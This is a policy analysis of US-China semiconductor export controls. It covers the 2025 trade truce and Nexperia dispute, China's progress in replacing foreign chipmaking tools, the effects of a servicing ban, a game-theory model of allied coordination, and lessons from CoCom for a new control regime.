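Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and germanium, and let Nexperia's Chinese factories resume exports. The United States would lower some tariffs and suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. A law firm's alert, *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, says the United States agreed to suspend the rule in return for China's delay of its October controls.

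The trade favored Beijing. The American rule had been in force for six weeks, while China's claim over foreign-made goods was not due to begin until 1 December. China suspended that part of its notice on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61* (2025).

Washington had made a similar concession in early July 2025, when it lifted restrictions on sales of chip design software to China as part of an arrangement to restore rare-earth supplies. It had imposed those restrictions in May. The older American controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place under both deals. Chinese retaliation has so far reversed new restrictions much more easily than established ones.

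### What has happened to the suspensions

Both governments have extended the truce, but only briefly.

| Measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

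The Chinese dates come from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China also extended by two months its suspension of an export ban on 16 American organisations, though exporters must still apply for licences to supply them (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

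China has kept some of its export controls, so the White House was too optimistic when it claimed that China's general licences would amount to removing every control imposed since 2023. The April 2025 licensing system for seven rare earths is still in force, according to Global Rift. China also still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users, as Global Times reports in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

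China does not retaliate against every American restriction. When BIS announced its rule on remote access to AI chips in mid-November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion and promised to do "what is necessary", according to People's Daily Online. But about a week later, the commerce ministry extended the suspension of the gallium ban. The ministry may have judged the rule too minor to risk the truce, or it may be waiting until January.

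### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes transistors and other cheap, basic chips used in almost every car. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought the company between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia's largest chip factory is in Hamburg, but before the dispute about 70% of its shipments came from an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

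BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025, American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, was a problem. *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (Dutch News, 2025) quotes their remark from court papers: "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced."

Zhang also clashed with his own managers. Since 2023 Dutch and European executives had been planning an independent supervisory board and a Western shareholder. He rejected the plans, dismissed several managers and ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed. Judges later found that this "bordered on recklessness".

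On 30 September 2025, the day after the affiliates rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that Zhang was improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign company, and that Europe might lose access to Nexperia's products in an emergency. In early October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under independent management. Members of Nexperia's board had asked the court to act, and the government says it had no part in that decision.

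China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors. Carmakers had small stocks and few tested alternatives. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning of factory closures, and Honda had cut production in North America (Tan, 2026, *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*). Nexperia's headquarters also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them.

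China began to ease its ban on 1 November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November as a gesture of goodwill. European carmakers needed until January 2026 to work around the shortage. The company remained split. In February the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended, according to its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The company has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports revenue of $389 million for the third quarter of 2026, which is about 25% below the company's quarterly average for 2025.

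Nexperia's Chinese half recovered faster than its former headquarters may have hoped. In China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), its managers say it found replacement wafers and began mass production on larger ones in under 11 months. But Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

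There is still no settlement. Wingtech is suing in Dongguan for about $1.2 billion and to regain control of Nexperia, and a court there has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and let the court-appointed officials look for investors, with fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys.

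Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China. It accuses the officials of planning an expropriation that would leave it with only a minority stake outside China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials deny this and say that returning control to Wingtech could endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, thinks the company could still reunite with its China operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

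### Did the United States leave an ally to pay?

Tan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Washington used the coming affiliates rule to demand Zhang's removal when it should have been coordinating with the Dutch, who then faced Chinese retaliation without a joint response. Events support his argument. The Dutch minister acted one day after the American rule, and China punished a company in the Netherlands rather than one in the United States.

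Karremans told parliament that no other country had pressured him, and the court said his order played no role in its ruling. Zhang also had a conflict of interest unrelated to BIS, so a Dutch court might have suspended him even if the United States had never listed Wingtech.

American pressure also made an old dispute about Nexperia's management urgent, and the company's Chinese owner could take the assembly plants with him. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court's preliminary view was that Nexperia had promised the Dutch state to change its governance because of the affiliates rule and then broken the promise. In its February ruling, the court saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions.

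The United States gave the Dutch some help by getting China to promise, as part of the truce, that Nexperia shipments would resume. This probably helped carmakers more than anything the Netherlands could have offered alone. The US government could suspend the affiliates rule within a few weeks, but doing so did not reunite Nexperia, which is still dealing with the consequences a year later.

### Pressure on Japan and the draft controls on AI

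In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking tools, and that Toyota feared for its supply of critical minerals. Japan announced plans for further controls anyway four months later.

Japan would have faced Chinese export restrictions even if it had stayed out of American chip policy. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about a possible conflict over Taiwan. China's 2010 halt in rare-earth exports to Japan was also unrelated to chips. The Netherlands has fewer political disputes with China, so Dutch ministers have better reason to think that restraint on export controls would protect them from retaliation.

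China has also prepared legal tools for future disputes. On 7 April 2026, five days after the MATCH Act was introduced in Congress, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures when foreign countries unlawfully apply their laws abroad. ASML could face Chinese penalties for obeying an American order, although the regulations let Beijing decide when to act.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft would cover running a restricted Chinese model on servers abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

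The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. On this evidence, the draft controls are hard to describe as retaliation. They would also do little harm to American AI companies, whose best models are ahead of China's. They could do more harm to foreign firms that want to run future Chinese models on their own servers. The controls would give Beijing one more thing to offer or withhold in negotiations.

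### Restraint or mutual support?

People who favour restraint can point out that the United States retreated twice in 2025, over design software and the affiliates rule. If Washington will withdraw a restriction as soon as magnets run short, imposing it achieves little and may do lasting damage to an ally. The MATCH Act creates a different risk because it would make tool controls hard for a president to suspend. A country that suffered retaliation over those controls could not count on the kind of deal that restarted Nexperia's exports.

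Advocates of mutual support reply that giving way encourages China to retaliate again. Tan notes that the United States and the EU together buy more than 30% of China's exports, and he thinks a joint threat to withhold machine tools or aircraft parts might have deterred the Nexperia ban. The gallium figures partly support him, since American buyers coped with a ban aimed at them alone while other countries kept selling. But nobody has tried a joint threat, and it would have to work quickly. During the Nexperia ban, Volkswagen was within weeks of closing factories. Every government in the group would also have had to accept losses to help a Dutch company.

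Restraint makes the most sense for new American rules that would add little, at least until the United States and its allies have other sources of magnets. It makes less sense as a general policy, because China has also used rare earths against Japan in disputes unrelated to export controls. Some materials could be stockpiled cheaply. Two years of American gallium consumption, excluding imported wafers, would cost about $22 million at 2025 prices. The US government also planned to buy up to 450 tonnes of magnet material in its 2025 financial year. Securing heavy rare earths will take much longer, which makes it hard for allied governments to promise to share them.

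If the president signs the defence bill containing the MATCH Act at the end of December, Beijing will have less than two weeks to decide whether to let the truce's suspension of its rare-earth controls expire on 10 January.

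## How long would controls hold before China replaces foreign tools?

China can respond to export controls by withholding magnets, but it can also make the controls pointless by building its own chipmaking tools. If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and all other suppliers stopped selling a tool at once, Chinese factories would go without it only until a Chinese company could make one that worked well enough. Coordinated controls therefore delay China, and the length of the delay depends on the tool. Chinese companies already sell many etching and deposition machines. They started producing immersion DUV machines in 2026, a handful at a time, and their EUV prototype has not yet made a chip.

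The substitution test used earlier for the 2022 rules, loss = s × (1 − b), also applies here, where s is the controlling countries' share of a tool and b is the fraction of that share that other suppliers replace. Under a unilateral control, s is the American share, and Japanese, Dutch and Chinese firms can all raise b. Under a coordinated control, s is the combined share of all participating countries, which is close to 1 for most advanced tools, and only Chinese firms can raise b. The worst-supplied step still limits the whole factory, so the controls keep some effect until b has risen at every step.

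How fast b rises depends mostly on know-how and components. A toolmaker learns by running its machines in a working factory, finding out why they spoil wafers and fixing them, a process that is hard to speed up with money. The toolmaker also needs parts. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML has 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. Meanwhile, Chinese factories can keep using the foreign tools they already own as long as somebody can maintain them.

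### Etching, deposition and cleaning

The best recent figures are in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It gives Chinese toolmakers' shares of world sales in 2025. They sell nearly everything at home, so their share of the Chinese market is much higher. The last column is an estimate of that share, based on the assumption that China buys a third of the world's tools of each kind. That was its overall share in 2023, judging by figures in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (Gregory Allen, CSIS, 2024).

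| Tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Rough share of sales in China |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | 38% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | 31% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 29% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | Under 1% |

These shares are growing quickly. Chinese firms' share of deposition tools rose by 2.4 percentage points in 2025, and their share of ion implanters, which adjust silicon's electrical properties, rose by 2.8. About a year earlier, the South China Morning Post had named ion implantation, lithography and inspection as the areas where China was making little progress.

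Another estimate comes from JW Insights, a Chinese research firm cited by 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. In 2025 Chinese tools made up 23% of Chinese factories' spending on equipment and 35% of installed tools, up from 25% of installed tools a year before. A jump that large probably means the firm counted tools installed during the year, since the share of everything on the factory floor could hardly change so fast. If so, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one:

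(23 / 35) ÷ (77 / 65) ≈ 0.55

Chinese firms sell cheaper kinds of tools and also compete hard on price. Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers reported revenue growth of 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most of their gross margins did not keep up (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). An official of China's equipment industry association says dozens of firms now make very similar products (Yicai Global, *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*).

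Market shares also don't show the difference between old and new chips. In late 2024, Allen found that factories used Chinese tools almost only to make older chips. The memory maker YMTC, which has tried harder than most to buy Chinese tools, wants 70% of its tools to be domestic but still needs foreign ones for its advanced flash memory (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

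### Immersion DUV and EUV

In July 2026 a source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The tech news site The Information had reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, to go first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) summarises both reports. Reuters expected deliveries later in the year, but the next day DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five machines had already reached factories for testing. None of the companies has confirmed these reports.

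ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The Chinese machines are also less precise and less reliable. Technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says it is very difficult to keep such complex machines running around the clock for a year (Liu and Cao, *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, 2026). A factory can spend months testing a machine before using it in production.

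The new machines also depend on foreign parts. ChinaTechNews reports that some critical parts come from Japan. Huawei has been funding lithography suppliers and coordinating their work. The Financial Times found that the project's main prototype, which SMIC has been testing since 2025, uses Zeiss lenses. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the report in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses presumably came out of ASML machines or through a middleman. Neither route could supply a large production line for long.

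In June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna, Low and colleagues used ASML's history to forecast that China would make immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. The news is consistent with their forecast, since five machines a year is not commercial scale. But if the company does make 20 usable machines in 2027, it could plausibly make enough for China's advanced factories by the early 2030s.

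EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype that generates EUV light. The government reportedly wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had made no working chips as of August 2026. One analyst puts China's EUV technology roughly where ASML's was in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*). ASML's customers began mass production with EUV about 15 years later.

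China could move faster than ASML did, because it knows which approach works and has hired engineers who worked on it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects China to have its own advanced lithography tools by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. Huang wants to sell more chips in China, so he has an interest in arguing that controls will fail. China seems capable of building a prototype EUV machine that makes some chips by 2030, but not of putting a fleet of them into daily production by then.

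### What Chinese factories can make today

SMIC's most advanced process is a third generation of its 7-nanometre technology, which uses multiple patterning on ASML's immersion machines. In late 2025 SMIC produced the Kirin 9030 Pro, a Huawei phone processor that was then the most advanced chip made in China. Kwang and Lee (2026) report in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that SemiAnalysis compared the chip's performance with that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. TechInsights examined the chip and found that its transistors were less densely packed than those made with the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020.

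SMIC does not publish its yields. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier. That figure may overstate SMIC's yield, since Huawei was still using its stockpile of dies from TSMC.

Memory is a tighter limit. CXMT is China's best hope for high-bandwidth memory, and the press reported in late 2025 that it was sending customers samples of HBM3, which SK Hynix had been mass-producing since 2022. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Each Huawei Ascend 910C processor needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for only 250,000 processors. Huawei announced the same month that its 2026 processors would use memory of its own design, but it did not say how many stacks it could make.

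| Huawei's AI chip output | Source |
|---|---|
| No more than 200,000 in 2025 | US government assessment |
| About 805,000 in 2025 | Outside estimate, SemiAnalysis |
| About 600,000 of the 910C model planned for 2026 | Unnamed sources, reported by Bloomberg in September 2025 |
| 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | Outside forecast of December 2025 by Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official |

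McGuire supports tighter controls. His percentages compare computing power, so they also reflect how much weaker each Huawei processor is. Huawei's production is growing, but he expects the gap to widen because Nvidia's is growing faster.

The think tank IAPS says in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* that the tool controls significantly set back China's AI chipmaking. They probably did, but Huawei also lost access to TSMC in 2020 and to Samsung's memory in 2024, so the gap with Nvidia results from all these controls together.

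### Did American controls start the drive for self-sufficiency?

Two CSIS studies from late 2024 disagree about whether the controls have sped up China's toolmaking. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that broad unilateral controls push Chinese factories to replace American tools with tools from China or from third countries such as Japan. Allen argues that China had decided to replace foreign tools long before the controls. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with sales to lose, supported the first study, and RAND, a research organisation whose clients include the US government, supported Allen's.

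Reinsch and colleagues report that Chinese factories bought 40% of their tools from domestic suppliers in 2023, up from 21% in 2022. Local firms won 47% of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders between January and August 2023, according to the broker Huatai Securities. American toolmakers told the researchers that Chinese officials were giving factories lists of approved domestic suppliers, and that some foreign competitors advertised their products as free of American parts. According to an investor in YMTC, the first choice is a usable Chinese tool, the second is a tool from any country except the United States, and the last is a new tool developed jointly with a supplier.

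Allen first cites Chinese policy documents. An official plan from 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for tools, including domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the DUV target by more than a year and a half. Allen also points to solar cells and electric cars, where China came to dominate without facing any American export controls.

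The company accounts that Allen collected show that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, although the 2024 figures are partly estimated. A growing share of these Chinese sales came from factories outside the United States. In 2016 their Chinese sales were about 1.1 times the value of tools shipped to China from the United States, and by 2024 they were 3.1 times that value. Allen thinks the controls probably pushed production abroad, which meant fewer American jobs even as the companies' sales grew.

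The studies disagree most about the share of Chinese-made tools in China in 2023. Allen puts it at 9.6% of spending and cites a 15% estimate from the research firm Bernstein, while Reinsch and colleagues put it at 40%. The 40% may be a share of machines rather than spending, which would be higher because Chinese tools are cheaper. But JW Insights counted only 25% of installed tools as Chinese in 2024, so 40% a year earlier looks too high.

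They also measure American sales differently. Reinsch and colleagues accept that sales grew but say they would have grown more without the controls, because American firms were losing share in a booming market. Allen compares China with other countries, which does not reveal which firms were gaining share inside China. He also thinks stockpiling explains much of the growth. Applied Materials' Chinese revenue fell by 16% in 2025, after the stockpiling eased, while Chinese toolmakers kept growing. That fits the design-out argument, although Reinsch and colleagues concede that public data on American losses are limited.

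Allen is convincing about the Chinese government's aims, but its plan did not make factories buy Chinese tools. Reinsch and colleagues point out that leading Chinese chipmakers often ignored the policy and bought the best foreign machines. Allen's evidence suggests that fear of the United States changed their minds. YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology in 2019, a year after the American ban on ZTE, even though no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time.

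US controls therefore probably did push China to replace American tools sooner, but much of that effect came from the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, before the 2022 rules. Relaxing the rules now would not undo it, because Chinese factories have learned that Washington can cut them off and would still have to plan for the chance that it could do so again.

### Replacing American suppliers or all of them

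Under a unilateral control, a Chinese factory or toolmaker can turn to Japanese and European suppliers. Under coordinated controls, it would have to find Chinese replacements for every restricted foreign tool and part. Suppose a factory uses 100 types of tool, of which 40 are American, 40 come from other foreign countries and 20 are Chinese. If only the American suppliers leave, and other foreign firms can replace 30 of their 40 tools, Chinese firms have to develop the remaining 10. If all foreign suppliers leave, Chinese firms have to develop 80. At eight new types a year, this takes a little over a year in the first case and ten years in the second.

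Coordination would also give China a stronger reason to hurry. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, now competes with Tokyo Electron for orders that American firms cannot accept. If Tokyo Electron had to refuse them too, Naura would get the sales and the factory experience it needs to improve its machines. ASML's warning that tighter limits will create Chinese rivals is strongest on this point. In the example, though, Chinese firms would have to work eight times as fast for coordination to help them replace foreign tools sooner.

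Allen doubts that Chinese toolmakers could speed up much. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before the 2022 controls and somewhat more slowly afterwards. One possible explanation, he suggests, is that the government and customers were already giving the firms about as much support as they could use well. However, his data exclude Huawei's toolmaking businesses and the lithography company SMEE, and a stronger push would matter most in lithography.

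The times below are rough judgements based on the evidence in this section. Each runs from the start of a control to Chinese production in useful quantities.

| Tool | If only American suppliers stop | If all foreign suppliers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Etching, deposition and cleaning for older chips | Under a year | One to three years, mostly to expand production |
| Etching and deposition for advanced chips | One to three years, with Japanese tools | Five years or more |
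| Inspection | Several years | Perhaps a decade |
| Immersion DUV | No American maker | Until the early or mid-2030s |
| EUV | No American maker | Until the mid- or late 2030s |

Past experience may be a poor guide if AI systems take over much of the engineering. That would speed up design more than manufacturing, since a company would still have to grind lenses and test its machines on real wafers.

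### What would happen if servicing stopped?

The table describes new tools, but Chinese factories already own enough foreign ones to keep making chips during a ban on new sales. ASML alone sent China roughly 90 immersion machines in 2024. If Aishengna meets its targets, it will have delivered about 25 by the end of 2027. A ban on servicing, which the first version of the MATCH Act proposed, would affect the machines already in China.

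Two cases suggest that the effect of controls depends on whether a factory is already running. In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that was about to start production, on the Entity List. American engineers left, and the company could not begin mass production as planned. YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, already had a working factory when it lost its American engineers in October 2022. It had to delay its expansion, but it kept producing and worked with Chinese toolmakers on replacement parts. By early 2025 its newest flash memory was among the densest on the market. YMTC could still get help from Dutch and Japanese engineers, though, so its recovery is weak evidence of what would happen if all foreign engineers left.

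Controls would probably affect uninstalled machines first. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb the equipment and spare parts they had bought. Allen took this to mean that many tools were waiting to be installed, and a factory would find it very hard to set up an immersion machine without ASML.

Installed machines would decline gradually. Local engineers can do routine maintenance, and stockpiled parts would cover many repairs in the first months. Then the machines would start to drift out of alignment as components wore out, and the factory would have to strip some machines to repair others. IO+'s unsourced estimate that yields would begin to suffer within 12 to 18 months is plausible for advanced chips, where small errors accumulate over many exposures. Suppose a worn machine spoils an extra 0.5%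 of chips at each critical exposure. Yield would fall to 95% of its former level for a simple chip with 10 such exposures (0.995¹⁰) and to 82% for an advanced chip with 40 (0.995⁴⁰).

A servicing ban would therefore reduce SMIC's output of AI chips well before it stopped Chinese factories from making chips for cars. The effect would be largest in the first few years, before Chinese companies learned to make the parts that wear out most often. The ban would give them a good reason to learn, and a spare part is easier to copy than a whole machine.

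Withdrawing foreign engineers would also stop them from teaching Chinese customers. Allen's industry sources say that before October 2022 the engineers' help sometimes included contract research on advanced chip processes. But the engineers also see what the factories are doing, and Reinsch and colleagues warn that the US government loses a source of information when American suppliers leave. Huawei already surprised US officials in 2023 when it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

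## What would coordinated controls need in order to work?

YMTC kept its factory running without American engineers partly because Dutch and Japanese engineers could still help. To cut off such help, several governments have to restrict the same things at about the same time, but each would gain if the others imposed the restrictions and it did not.

### Why each supplier prefers to sell

Imagine two countries, A and B, that make competing etching machines. Each can allow sales to China or restrict them. The payoffs below are invented:

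- A country that sells earns 6.
- If the other country restricts, the seller also takes over some of its customers, worth another 3.
- If both restrict, each gains 8 in security. If only one does, China still gets most of the machines, and each gains 1.

The first number in each cell is A's total and the second is B's.

| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A sells** | 10, 1 | 6, 6 |

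If B restricts, A gets 8 by restricting and 10 by selling. If B sells, A gets 1 by restricting and 6 by selling. A therefore sells whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 6 when they could have had 8 if both had restricted.

More generally, a country that expects the other to restrict will do the same only if:

V − v > m + g

V is the security value if both countries restrict sales, v is the security value if only one does, m is the value of a country's own sales, and g is the value of the business it could take from the other country. In this example, joining the restriction adds 7 points of security value (V − v = 8 − 1), while selling brings in 9 points (m + g = 6 + 3), so the country does better by 2 points if it sells. The next table shows what could change this result.

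| Change | If the other restricts: restrict or sell | If the other sells: restrict or sell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 or 10 | 1 or 6 | Both sell |
| Compensation of 3 for restricting | 11 or 10 | 4 or 6 | Each restricts if it expects the other to |
| Penalty of 3 for selling | 8 or 7 | 1 or 3 | Each restricts if it expects the other to |
| Joint restriction worth 11, not 8 | 11 or 10 | 1 or 6 | Each restricts if it expects the other to |
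| Penalty of 6 for selling | 8 or 4 | 1 or 0 | Both restrict |

Modest compensation, a modest penalty or greater concern about China could each make joint restriction possible, but none guarantees it, because each government still has to believe that the other will restrict too. Only a heavy penalty makes restricting the better choice whatever the other does. The MATCH Act would impose a penalty of this kind on allied companies.

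The country that cares most about security can gain enough from joint restriction to compensate the other for taking part. If A valued joint restriction at 14, it could give B 3 points and keep 11, which is more than it would get from any other outcome.

Countries also deal with each other year after year, so B can threaten to resume sales if A cheats. With the numbers in the first table, that threat is enough to deter cheating if each country values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But the threat works badly for chipmaking tools, because a machine sold during one year of cheating can make chips for decades, and B may not find out about the sale until much later.

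The game describes ordinary etching tools fairly well. American firms cannot sell them to SMIC's advanced factories, while Tokyo Electron often can, which puts the United States in the top right-hand cell. The game describes immersion lithography less well, because the United States has no sales to give up and is asking the Netherlands and Japan to bear nearly all the cost.

### How CoCom worked

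The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted Western sales to communist countries from 1950 until 31 March 1994. Its 17 members were Japan, Australia and all the NATO countries except Iceland. It had no treaty and only a small office in Paris, and each member enforced the controls under its own law.

Members agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. A government that wanted to export a listed item usually had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it. This veto dealt with the problem that now divides the US and Dutch governments, which control the same machine but license it differently. It also bound the United States, which by the late 1970s was asking for more exceptions than any other member.

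The United States could change its allies' incentives. Western Europe depended on American troops and, in the early years, on American aid. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed the United States to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The allies also shared a fear of the Soviet army, which was stationed in East Germany.

They gave up little trade in return. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out that the Soviet and Chinese economies had largely isolated themselves from the West, which made the controls much easier to maintain. China is now deeply integrated into the world economy, and no Western toolmaker depended on the Soviet Union as much as ASML depends on China.

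During the Cold War, CoCom members agreed less about China than about the Soviet Union. After the Korean War began, they applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade and abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957, and most other members soon did the same. Today's suppliers are in a similar position. The Dutch government accepts that advanced chips have military uses, but China does not threaten Dutch territory as the Soviet Union did. Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to fear China, but it also has more trade to lose.

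### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known failure involved machines for making submarine propellers. In the early 1980s, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links bought advanced milling machines that could cut smoother, quieter propellers, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. No CoCom member could legally sell them. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, wanted the $17 million contract and worked with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker that supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. Lawyers who later investigated for Toshiba told the Christian Science Monitor that the company's top managers had approved the sale.

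The two firms delivered eight machines between 1982 and 1984, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. CoCom had no inspectors and learned of the sale in late 1985, when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to it. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They acted only in 1987, after the United States gave them more evidence.

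Toshiba was one of several offenders. Norwegian police found that companies in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany had supplied Soviet buyers with 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, using Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Companies in at least six countries were making such sales even though their governments had agreed to restrict them.

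Congress responded in 1988 by banning imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, against the wishes of the Reagan administration, which preferred to work with Japan and Norway on enforcement. Japan tightened its controls, and almost three years after the scandal, a paper published by the National Academies described the Japanese system as far more rigorous than before. American anger surely contributed, but Japan's own officials had to make the changes.

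### Proposals for a new regime

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than 30 governments imposed similar export controls on it within weeks. In *COCOM's daughter*, Wolf and Weinstein saw this as a chance to create a permanent regime, because earlier American attempts to persuade allies to use export controls for more than non-proliferation had failed. Wolf is the former Commerce official who criticised the 2023 arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands, and Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University.

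Most proposals for coordinated controls would keep the Wassenaar Arrangement and the three other existing regimes, and add a new one without Russia. Weinstein recommended this to a congressional commission but warned that the approach used against Russia would produce very different results with China, because so many supply chains run through China. CSIS has also called for a new regime covering chips, AI and other emerging technologies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies*.

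Liza Tobin, a former National Security Council official, prefers a separate small group for each technology, made up of the countries that can produce it (Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says*, 2022). This suits chipmaking tools well, because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea could cover most of the important ones, and five members would have fewer vetoes than Wassenaar's 42. A group on AI chips would also need Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. An informal committee like CoCom could include Taiwan more easily than a treaty could.

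Whatever its form, the arrangement would need most of the following parts.

| Part | Who wants it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A common list of tools and factories | Wolf, Weinstein, Tobin | EU law has no equivalent of the Entity List |
| The same licensing policy | Sponsors of the MATCH Act | The Dutch judge each sale on its merits |
| Rules on servicing and components | Wolf, sponsors of the MATCH Act | Allied law rarely covers an engineer's work, and many parts have ordinary uses |
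| Shared intelligence and customs data | US State Department | Business secrets and protection of intelligence sources |
| The same starting date | Partly the MATCH Act | Different legal procedures in each country |
| Cost-sharing | Park | Legislatures would be paying profitable foreign companies |
| Help against retaliation | Tan | Members not under attack would have to accept losses |

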